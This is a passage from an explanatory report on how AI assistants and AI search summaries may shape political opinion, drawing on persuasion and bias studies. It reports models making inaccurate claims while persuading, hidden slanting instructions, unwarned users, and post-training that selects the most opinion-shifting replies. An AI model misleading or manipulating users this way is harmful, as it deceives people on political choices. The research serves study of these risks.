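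The estimate depends on how long each conversation lasts. At 15 minutes each, the regular user would spend 7.5 hours a year on politics, as much as the student spends on rent control. But under any reasonable assumptions, the average user would still spend far less time than a whole school course or a nightly news habit takes. Some people spend much more than the average. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told NPR that he spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT in one session. That may be as much time as a typical user spends on political conversations in a year.

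Time is also an unreliable measure of influence. The extra Fox News viewing that Martin and Yurukoglu linked to a higher Republican vote was only a little over two hours a year, and the search experiments took minutes. So two or three hours a year with an assistant could be enough to matter, especially if much of that time falls just before a vote and the user is paying close attention. But Fox News consistently leaned one way, and an assistant's answers would have to do the same to have a comparable effect on the public as a whole.

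The table may overstate how much of a student's time involves political influence, because much of a social studies course covers matters that few people dispute. It may also overstate the time for news, which includes weather, sport and crime. Anthropic's category is broad too, and includes questions that are unlikely to change anyone's politics, such as how to renew a passport.

### Political content that the counts miss

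Survey figures could still understate people's exposure to AI-written political content, because many people see it without opening an assistant. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025), 65 per cent of US adults said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, including 45 per cent who did so often or extremely often, and 13 per cent were not sure. That audience is much larger than the 8 per cent who were using chatbots for election information, and Princeton CITP warns that surveys on AI and elections may leave it out.

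AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that the share of adults who use AI-powered search results daily rose from 7 per cent in 2024 to 15 per cent in 2026. The share who use chatbots daily rose from 6 to 11 per cent over the same period.

Most of these summaries have nothing to do with politics, and people may not read the ones they see. The Reuters Institute points out that Google withholds AI summaries from some searches about breaking news but shows them for more general questions related to the news. A search for the result of a rent control vote might return only news stories, while a search for how rent control works might well return a summary. The choice of facts and framing matters most in general searches like the second.

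Requests that seem unpolitical can also lead to political content. A tenant who asks for help with a letter to her landlord may get an explanation of what the law allows and why. A student who asks for an essay outline on housing gets a selection of arguments. Anthropic's 5.75 per cent includes some conversations like these, which is why it is about 11 times the share for elections and voting. A survey limited to election information will miss most of these conversations, partly because the users would not describe them as political.

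Assistants can also reach people indirectly. Independent en Español reported that Lakshmi Iyer, a writer in Pennsylvania, used Claude to build Ballot Lookup, a website where voters can see who is running and what the candidates' positions are. Voters who use the site may never have used an assistant themselves. It is still unclear how much of this indirect exposure there is and how much of it people absorb, so it would be wrong to simply replace Pew's 8 per cent with 65.

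### Whether the scale is new

Long before ChatGPT existed, a national broadcaster or a search engine could expose a large part of a country to a single company's choices, so the ability to influence millions of people at once does not set assistants apart. Most American homes had a television by the end of the 1950s, and search engines have reached most adults in rich countries since the 2000s. Assistants are still well behind as a source of news. The Reuters Institute found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used route to news, overtaking television and news organisations' own websites and apps.

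Assistants are new in that they can reach as many people as a broadcaster and also answer each person's objections, which a teacher can do only for a few classes. Once a developer has trained a model, each further conversation needs some computing power but no additional person. Without assistants, holding a million five-minute conversations in a day would take more than 10,000 people, each working eight hours without a break.

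Those 10,000 people would also have different opinions, so their influence on the public would largely cancel out, whereas a single model could lean the same way in every conversation.

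## One written answer in place of a list of links

A search engine that only ranks pages leaves the reader to decide which to open and what to make of them. After ranking the pages, a system that writes an answer selects some of them, picks out passages, combines these into new sentences and usually adds links. An assistant that answers without searching the web writes from what its model learned in training.

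Suppose a tenant asks whether rent control works, and the system finds pages by an economist, a tenants' union, a landlords' association and a city housing department. A list of links would show her all four names, and she could tell without opening any page that two of the sources have an interest in the answer. A written answer might combine the four pages into one sentence: "Rent control helps existing tenants but tends to reduce the supply of housing." That is a fair summary of Kholodilin's review, but it doesn't show who made which claim, and only the words "tends to" reflect the 4 studies out of 16 that did not find a smaller supply.

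### How merging changes the content

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to Google and to an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search. For a sample of the queries, they estimated how much of each cited page's content appeared in the answer. In Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its results pages), social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average cited source. Pages of under 200 words scored 18 points below, and Wikipedia scored 5 points above.

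The links beneath a summary can therefore make the text appear to draw on a wider range of sources than it does. An answer about rent control might link to a tenants' forum and contain almost nothing from it. But language models produced these estimates, and Huang and colleagues did not have people check them.

The wording also becomes less tentative. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5 per cent of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered without searching, 1.5 per cent when it searched, and 1.0 per cent in Google's summaries. Words expressing certainty became rarer too, but by less. Huang and colleagues conclude that the summaries sound more confident than their sources justify. That is plausible, but they compared the summaries with GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, not with the source pages, which may have sounded just as confident.

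In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared Google's summaries with the pages they cite. They split about 7,500 summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model check each one, after confirming on a sample that its verdicts nearly always matched those of human judges. The cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims. The pages did not mention most of these, but they contradicted 2.7 per cent of all claims. For another 1.4 per cent, the pages contradicted each other and the summary gave only one version. This last figure would probably be higher for policy disputes, since half of the queries were about sport.

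News editors and textbook writers have always merged sources like this. A reporter who writes that economists doubt rent control has also settled a disagreement for the reader, so in this respect a written answer is closer to a news story than to a page of search results. Merging can also make people's reading more balanced. Many searchers in the older ranking experiments probably stopped before they reached the other side, and a fair two-paragraph answer would have shown them both sides.

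### What a summary does to attitudes

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* tested whether a summary above a list of links affects readers' opinions when they still have the links. In April 2025, 2,004 American adults each looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Four in five participants also saw a 100-word AI summary. The researchers had told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write it from those results but to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

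People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw only the results, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Summaries of harms also shifted, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

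Summaries changed attitudes more when they were at the top of the page than in the middle, but the difference was clear only for summaries of harms (0.17 SD). Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI more.

The summaries added no facts to those already on the page, and people spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so emphasis alone seems to have swayed them. But the researchers had asked for one-sided summaries, and the result may not apply to Google's usual ones. Participants also had no question of their own to answer and could not click on any of the results.

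*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's default answer affects readers' opinions. The 1,912 American participants read about two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia and others read summaries by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For two other versions, they first gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

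Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading the default GPT-4o summaries, a shift of 0.14 SD, or 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. The deliberately liberal version shifted answers twice as far, and the conservative version shifted them 0.13 SD the other way. In further tests, GPT-4o tended to frame a range of similar events in a liberal way, so the lean was probably not limited to these two.

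The default result still needs replicating. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no clear effect in any group, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured there being none. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but an effect that appears only when the groups are combined is not very secure. By the comparative definition of slant that Gentzkow and colleagues use, GPT-4o's summaries in the experiment were slightly to the left of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline, however, so this result doesn't show which of the two is closer to neutral.

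In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says the effects were modest and that he had half expected to find none. His group chose events because few people know about them, and he thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nobody's views. Local ballot measures may be closer in familiarity to the Seattle strike than to September 11. Karell suggests that small effects could add up over many uses, though nobody has tested this yet.

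### Equal knowledge and slant

The UK AI Security Institute, whose survey on chatbots and the 2024 general election appears above, also ran trials of what people learn from chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four issues: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used a search engine, while others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French developer Mistral. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four issues before and after their research, so the two issues they had not researched served as a comparison.

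Doing research increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones, almost equally in the chatbot and search groups. The estimated gain was 0.26, and the difference between the groups was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to agree with whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed people's beliefs more than the default did.

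These results are good evidence that the chatbots did not misinform people more than search engines did. They are much weaker evidence about slant, because a source can be both accurate and slanted. If two tenants read about rent control, one might learn that it lowers rents in controlled homes, and the other that it leads developers to build fewer homes. Their scores on a test of true and false statements would improve equally, but they might then vote on opposite sides.

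Luettgau and colleagues also asked about political beliefs, which are a more direct test of slant. After researching an issue, people agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, and the shift was again about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine. A large difference in average lean between these chatbots and ordinary search therefore looks unlikely, at least on these four issues. Both may still have moved people in the same direction because accurate information on some of the issues favours progressive statements, or because the models share a lean with the web pages they learned from.

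The search and chatbot groups moved equally far on average, so the influence was similarly strong, but far fewer decision-makers set its direction in the chatbot group. People in the search group each chose their own pages, written by many different people, while everyone in the chatbot group got their information from one of three models.

The trials used models from 2024, mostly without web search, and left out models known for a strong political bias. Search engines may also have shown AI summaries to some of the search group, which would make the two groups more alike. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, a preprint, reports less reassuring results about knowledge from an experiment with 922 people in the United States and India. Those who used GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation. The researchers had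 built their own chatbot, and the articles it found were less relevant than those from Google News, which may explain part of the result.

### Where the answers come from

The pages an assistant draws on can also slant its answer. Zhou and colleagues studied which of 8,082 news and media websites people visited from ordinary search results and from five assistants in 2025. Visits from assistants were 3 to 8 times more concentrated than visits from search. The table covers search and the assistants with the least and most concentrated visits. The third column converts the concentration index into the number of equally popular sites that would produce the same value.

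| Route to the site | Concentration index (× 10,000) | Equivalent number of equal sites | Factual score (0 is best, 10 worst) | Slant (−10 far left, +10 far right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 57 | 175 | 2.50 | −0.43 |
| Grok | 166 | 60 | 2.18 | −0.47 |
| Perplexity | 475 | 21 | 1.68 | −0.41 |

All five assistants sent people to more reliable sites on average than search did. ChatGPT and Gemini were close to search on slant. Claude was the exception at −0.72, but its gap of 0.29 from search is small on a 20-point scale. The mix of sites differed more than these averages suggest. Sites that raters placed in the political centre received 53 to 66 per cent of visits from assistants but 31 per cent of visits from search, where left-leaning and right-leaning sites balanced each other more.

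The type of source also differed. Newspapers received 24 per cent of the visits from search and 6 to 13 per cent of those from assistants, while academic journals received 2 per cent from search and 10 to 16 per cent from assistants. So someone who asks an assistant about rent control is more likely to end up at an economist's paper, and less likely to read a newspaper story about a Boston landlord who wants a cap.

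Publishers are partly responsible for this pattern. By the end of 2025, 3,224 of the sites had at some point blocked at least one assistant from retrieving their pages, and the most reliable newspapers were especially likely to. Blocking Perplexity cut a site's visits from Perplexity by nearly half, and much of that traffic went to other large sites that hadn't blocked it.

Visits are an imperfect measure of which pages shape an answer, because an assistant may draw on ten pages while the reader opens one or none. Studies of Google's AI Overviews have counted citations instead, with conflicting results. In Xu and colleagues' sample, the five most cited sites accounted for 20 per cent of citations in the summaries, whereas the top five accounted for 47 per cent of links on the first page of results. The summaries' sources also scored higher for credibility, at 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale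 from 0 to 1.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared AI search with traditional search by running the same 12,000 queries from 243 countries and territories in 2024 and 2025. AI search drew more on the most popular sites and on low-credibility sources. It also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. The text of its results varied less in every category of information.

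Xu and colleagues used trending American queries from spring 2026 and a finer scale of credibility, so the two studies' results may differ because of their methods or because Google changed its system between them. It is therefore unclear how credible the sources behind Google's summaries are. The evidence for better sources is stronger for standalone assistants. Sourcing also varies between search companies. According to *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), summaries from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, showed fewer websites than Google's Chinese-language summaries and relied more heavily on a few of them.

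### An audit before the 2024 elections

Ordinary search results can also lean politically. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used automated users to enter neutral queries, such as "Who should I vote for", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo shortly before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They put similar questions to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in the same period, then counted the parties, politicians and issues that came up in about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers.

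In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it came up more than all other families combined. Damião and colleagues compared such counts with polls, earlier election results and media coverage, and concluded that these factors did not fully explain the counts. The chatbots were more balanced and more likely to refuse to answer, though they too mentioned the far right and the Greens more than expected.

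In the United States, 83 per cent of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. The share fell to 62 per cent without the economy, which matters to nearly everyone. The other three engines were fairly balanced. Together, the two chatbots mentioned the issues of greatest concern to Republicans almost twice as often as those of greatest concern to Democrats. Copilot's mix of issues closely resembled Bing's and tilted slightly towards Democratic issues, though the tilt could be due to chance. Microsoft runs both, so Copilot may simply have reproduced the mix in the search results it used.

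The audit counts a headline warning about a far-right party the same as one praising it. Its chatbot sample was also small, and developers have since replaced those models. Still, the audit shows that a move from search to an assistant could reduce a political lean as easily as introduce one.

### How often people check

Readers can still recover some of what a summary leaves out by opening its sources. The Reuters Institute found that 4 per cent of survey respondents in 27 countries always or often click through to news sites from chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. These are shares of all respondents, only 9 per cent of whom used chatbots for news. Among those users, about 44 per cent always or often click through.

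Chatbot users look much more careful than search users, but this relies on their own account of their habits, which is probably flattering. Those who clicked through were more likely than search users to say they did so to verify the news or learn about its source. These chatbot users are also unusually interested in news and chose to ask a chatbot about it.

People who see an AI summary during an ordinary search are less likely to click on a result. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew analysis in which Americans clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. According to Huang and colleagues, the same analysis found that people clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Summaries tend to appear for questions that need less further reading, so the comparison could exaggerate their effect.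 But Xu and colleagues report that in a randomised field experiment, summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent without increasing users' satisfaction.

Even without a summary, most visits in the Pew data ended without a click. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that up to 68 per cent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to another website. Many of those searches were probably for the weather or a football score. Still, most people who used a list of links did not open several pages and compare them.

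### Search engines that write answers

Much of the evidence on written answers comes from Google, whose AI Overviews have 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Common Sense Media's *Google Search* notes that users cannot turn them off. Since May 2026, each overview has had a box for follow-up questions that leads into a conversation, so asking Google a question may now be much like asking ChatGPT.

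How often a search returns a summary depends on the query's topic and wording. Xu and colleagues got one for 14 per cent of all their queries and 7.5 per cent of those about politics. The share was 65 per cent for queries that began with a question word and 84 per cent for those that began with "how".

Google decides which queries get an AI summary, and it can change its policy without telling anyone. When Aral and colleagues ran the same Covid queries in 2024 and 2025, the share that returned AI answers rose from 1 per cent to 66 per cent. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that the summaries also vary with political context in Australia.

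An assistant answers nearly every question in its own words, with or without sources. Google still puts a ranked list of links below its summary, and every summary that Xu and colleagues collected cited at least one page. But giving a single written answer distinguishes assistants much less from the search engines of 2026 than from those of a few years ago.

Replacing a list of links with one written answer also seems to concentrate influence over opinion more than it strengthens it. A one-sided summary can move people by a quarter of a standard deviation, but so far there is little evidence that an assistant's default answers move them further than searching for themselves would. A search company already chooses the order of links to pages that thousands of other people write, but with a written answer, one company's model also chooses the words that most users will read.

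## Whether back-and-forth conversation persuades more

Someone writing a leaflet against rent control has to guess what a reader will object to. If the leaflet has 200 words on housing supply and the reader is mainly worried about losing her flat, most of it won't address her concern. In a conversation, she can state that worry and get a reply, and she can ask for evidence on the one point she doubts. Taking part may also hold her attention for longer than a page would. These are good reasons to expect an assistant to persuade more than a text with the same slant, although a conversation also gives her more chances to push back.

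### A conversation against a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after talking, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

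Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than GPT-4o's message did. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 3.60 points (52 per cent). These figures imply shifts of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation, so a minute of reading moved opinions roughly two-thirds as far as nine minutes of discussion.

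The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because a nine-minute conversation also contains far more text and evidence than 200 words. A long article might have closed part of the gap. An earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that messages designed to make people think harder through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, so they could detect a 3-point difference that a smaller study might miss. Their result is probably the better guide to whether conversation has an advantage, but it is less useful for explaining why.

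### What makes a model more persuasive

The same experiments compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. The table gives the average gain from each, in percentage points.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
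| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The post-training method that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

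The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's post-training probably explains why one is more persuasive. The gain is larger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer can therefore make an assistant noticeably more persuasive through an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to.

The researchers compared eight strategies for instructing the model. A basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, produced a shift of 8.3 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, the best result of the eight. Two techniques from the literature on human persuasion did worse than the basic prompt. These were moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging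 personal experiences.

Hackenburg's group then counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could check. Strategies that produced more of these claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The count explained an estimated 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models post-trained by their developers.

More claims usually meant more errors. A language model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed the same pattern. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, opinions shifted by an average of 15.9 points (26.5 among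 people who had disagreed at the start), and nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded anyone. When the researchers told one version of Llama to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce a lot of evidence probably runs short of accurate facts and starts using false ones. A tenant in such a conversation about rent control might therefore change her mind partly because of made-up figures.

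### Conversations about candidates

Voters usually have firmer views on candidates than on policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a conversation could shift those views before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* puts the US sample at 2,306 people, each of whom talked with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model was instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge what the person already thought.

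Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. The typical shift on policy issues in the Levers experiments was much larger. Almost all Americans had an opinion of Trump by late 2024, and familiarity seems to limit persuasion here, as it did when Epstein and Robertson showed slanted search rankings to Indian voters. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Ballot measures are among the subjects voters most often want an assistant's help with, so that result may be closer to real use than the one on Trump and Harris.

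The models in these experiments also persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, and in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), political communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what models "know" and spread errors unevenly, even when the models are told to be honest. An assistant could therefore treat two candidates unequally without being asked to.

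### AI against debaters and canvassers

These results don't show whether a model persuades better than a person would in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared the two directly, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people exchanged text messages about one of ten UK policies with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to use facts. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and six turns. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

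Among the human persuaders, the best of the experts and selected amateurs could win up to £1,000. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

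| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive on all ten policies, and no individual human did better than the average AI conversation by more than chance would explain. Among people who opposed the policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on which group the human came from.

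Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had moved people, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points in the table comes from a comparison within that experiment. Measured the same way, the lead was 6.0 points before the coaching.

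Shortening and slowing the AI's replies did close the gap. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held a version of the AI to about 50 words a message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

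Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can put into a conversation of a given length. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. They also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but their ratings of how well the other party understood them by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent, which suggests that people were responding to the quantity of evidence without being able to judge its quality.

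The explanation fits the evidence well but may be incomplete. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded no better. The debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim, or persuaded them in some other way as well. The experiment also limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

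Some features of the set-up favoured the AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not begin typing until the other person had replied. Canvassers presumably do most of their work in person, where tone and expression help them. But a fourth experiment gave them a task much closer to their usual work. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence.

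### How long the effects last

Much of the shift wears off. In the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect lasted for more than a month, according to a referee's summary in the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in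 advance, but people who had talked with an AI returned at about the same rate as people who had talked with a human.

People who still leaned towards the AI's position most of a year later probably hadn't just been polite to the researchers. But the remaining effect of 1.9 points is small, and a conversation in January would matter much less to a November election than one the week before it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that repeated conversations might sustain or compound the effect, though nobody has tested this. By the rough estimate given earlier, a regular user spends about 2.5 hours a year on politics with an assistant, enough for ten or so conversations of this length, whereas Fox News could renew its effect every evening.

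### What human speed means for teachers

Teachers have always been able to answer a student's own objections, so the result with the slowed-down AI applies most directly to them. It suggests that an assistant is more persuasive in conversation than a well-prepared person largely because it is faster. A teacher who had researched rent control as thoroughly as the debaters researched their policies, and who discussed it with a single student in typed messages, might be about as persuasive as an assistant held to her pace.

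But teachers can speak several times faster than the debaters wrote. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a teacher could say about 2,100 words in 14 minutes, while the AI's six replies came to fewer than 1,800. She probably can't produce a dozen relevant studies on whichever objection a student raises, though. Class size limits her more, since a 45-minute lesson shared equally among 25 students leaves each of them less than two minutes of individual discussion.

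The experiment leaves out many of a teacher's advantages. Its persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. A teacher can also assign a reading and return to the subject the following week. If the effect of one conversation fades within months, a year-long course may well have a larger lasting effect than a single conversation with an assistant, even if each lesson persuades less.

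### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

All these experiments are limited as guides to everyday use because the researchers told the models to persuade and paid people to take part. A tenant who asks an assistant about rent control usually hasn't told it to persuade her, and she can stop when she gets bored. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey.

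According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. That may have made them wary and reduced the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) supports this. ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to persuade people of economists' consensus view on a subject they had misunderstood, and it persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased.

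Two smaller studies gave models a slant without telling them to change anyone's mind. One, by researchers at the University of Washington, involved 299 Democrats and Republicans, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. The participants used ChatGPT to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. For some of them, the researchers added a hidden instruction to every message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat". PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* reports that these conversations significantly influenced people's views, and that nobody had warned the participants of a possible bias.

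The other study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used a gentler slant. In it, 336 people decided on changes to US defence spending with the help of a chatbot. Those whose chatbot framed the question around particular values made significantly different choices from those with a neutral one, even though the researchers had controlled the content. The study covers only one policy, but it suggests that a conversation can influence people through framing alone, without false claims or open partisanship.

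*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the closest test of an ordinary assistant. Each of its 4,088 American participants talked with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, including taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbot design. The rest discussed travel, as a control. For the policy discussions, the researchers' only instruction to the model was not to reveal its name or company. These participants began with a message, which they could edit, asking the model to be a "discussion partner" and help them explore their own views.

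Even so, about 44 per cent of participants said the conversation had changed their views, and average opinions moved significantly compared with the control group. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest beside those in the Levers experiments. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and populations, but smaller shifts are what one would expect if the instruction to persuade explains a good part of the larger effects in Levers.

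Hewitt and colleagues also compared these shifts with those in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, and organisers measure opinions before and after. Across the 65 proposals, the average shift after talking with an assistant tended to be in the same direction as in the polls. Conversations about travel showed no such pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that the assistant's influence was broadly desirable, since it resembled what happens when people have time to learn and argue. This interpretation depends on accepting the polls as a standard, and they acknowledge that somebody has to choose the facts in the briefing material too.

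Discussion with other citizens had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but discussion with an assistant did not. One possible reason is mirroring, in which an assistant shifts its answers towards the user's opinion, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

The six models did not differ significantly in how they moved opinions, but the test was weak because only about 40 people discussed each topic with each model. If the models do push in the same direction, they count as fewer than six independent sources.

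### How far conversation sets assistants apart

An assistant can reply to a reader's objection, which a newspaper or a ranked list of links can't do. An editor can print a rebuttal to the objections she expects, but she can't hear the reader's own. A searcher can get a similar result more slowly by entering her objection as a new query and finding a page about it. This contrast applies only to search that returns links, not to Google's summaries, which have a box for follow-up questions.

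When Luettgau and colleagues compared ordinary conversations with assistants to ordinary searches, people spent about as long on each, and their political beliefs changed by about the same amount. The large effects of conversation have appeared when someone gave the model a side to argue. Even then, part of the advantage over a written message probably comes from the amount of evidence, which a long article could also supply.

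Teachers and AI assistants can both respond to the individual, but an assistant can supply more facts per minute. The larger difference may be how easily someone could use that ability to persuade people. A government that wanted every teacher to argue for rent control would have to win over or compel many thousands of them, whereas a developer could get an assistant to do it by changing a system prompt in an afternoon.

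## Answers adapted to the individual user

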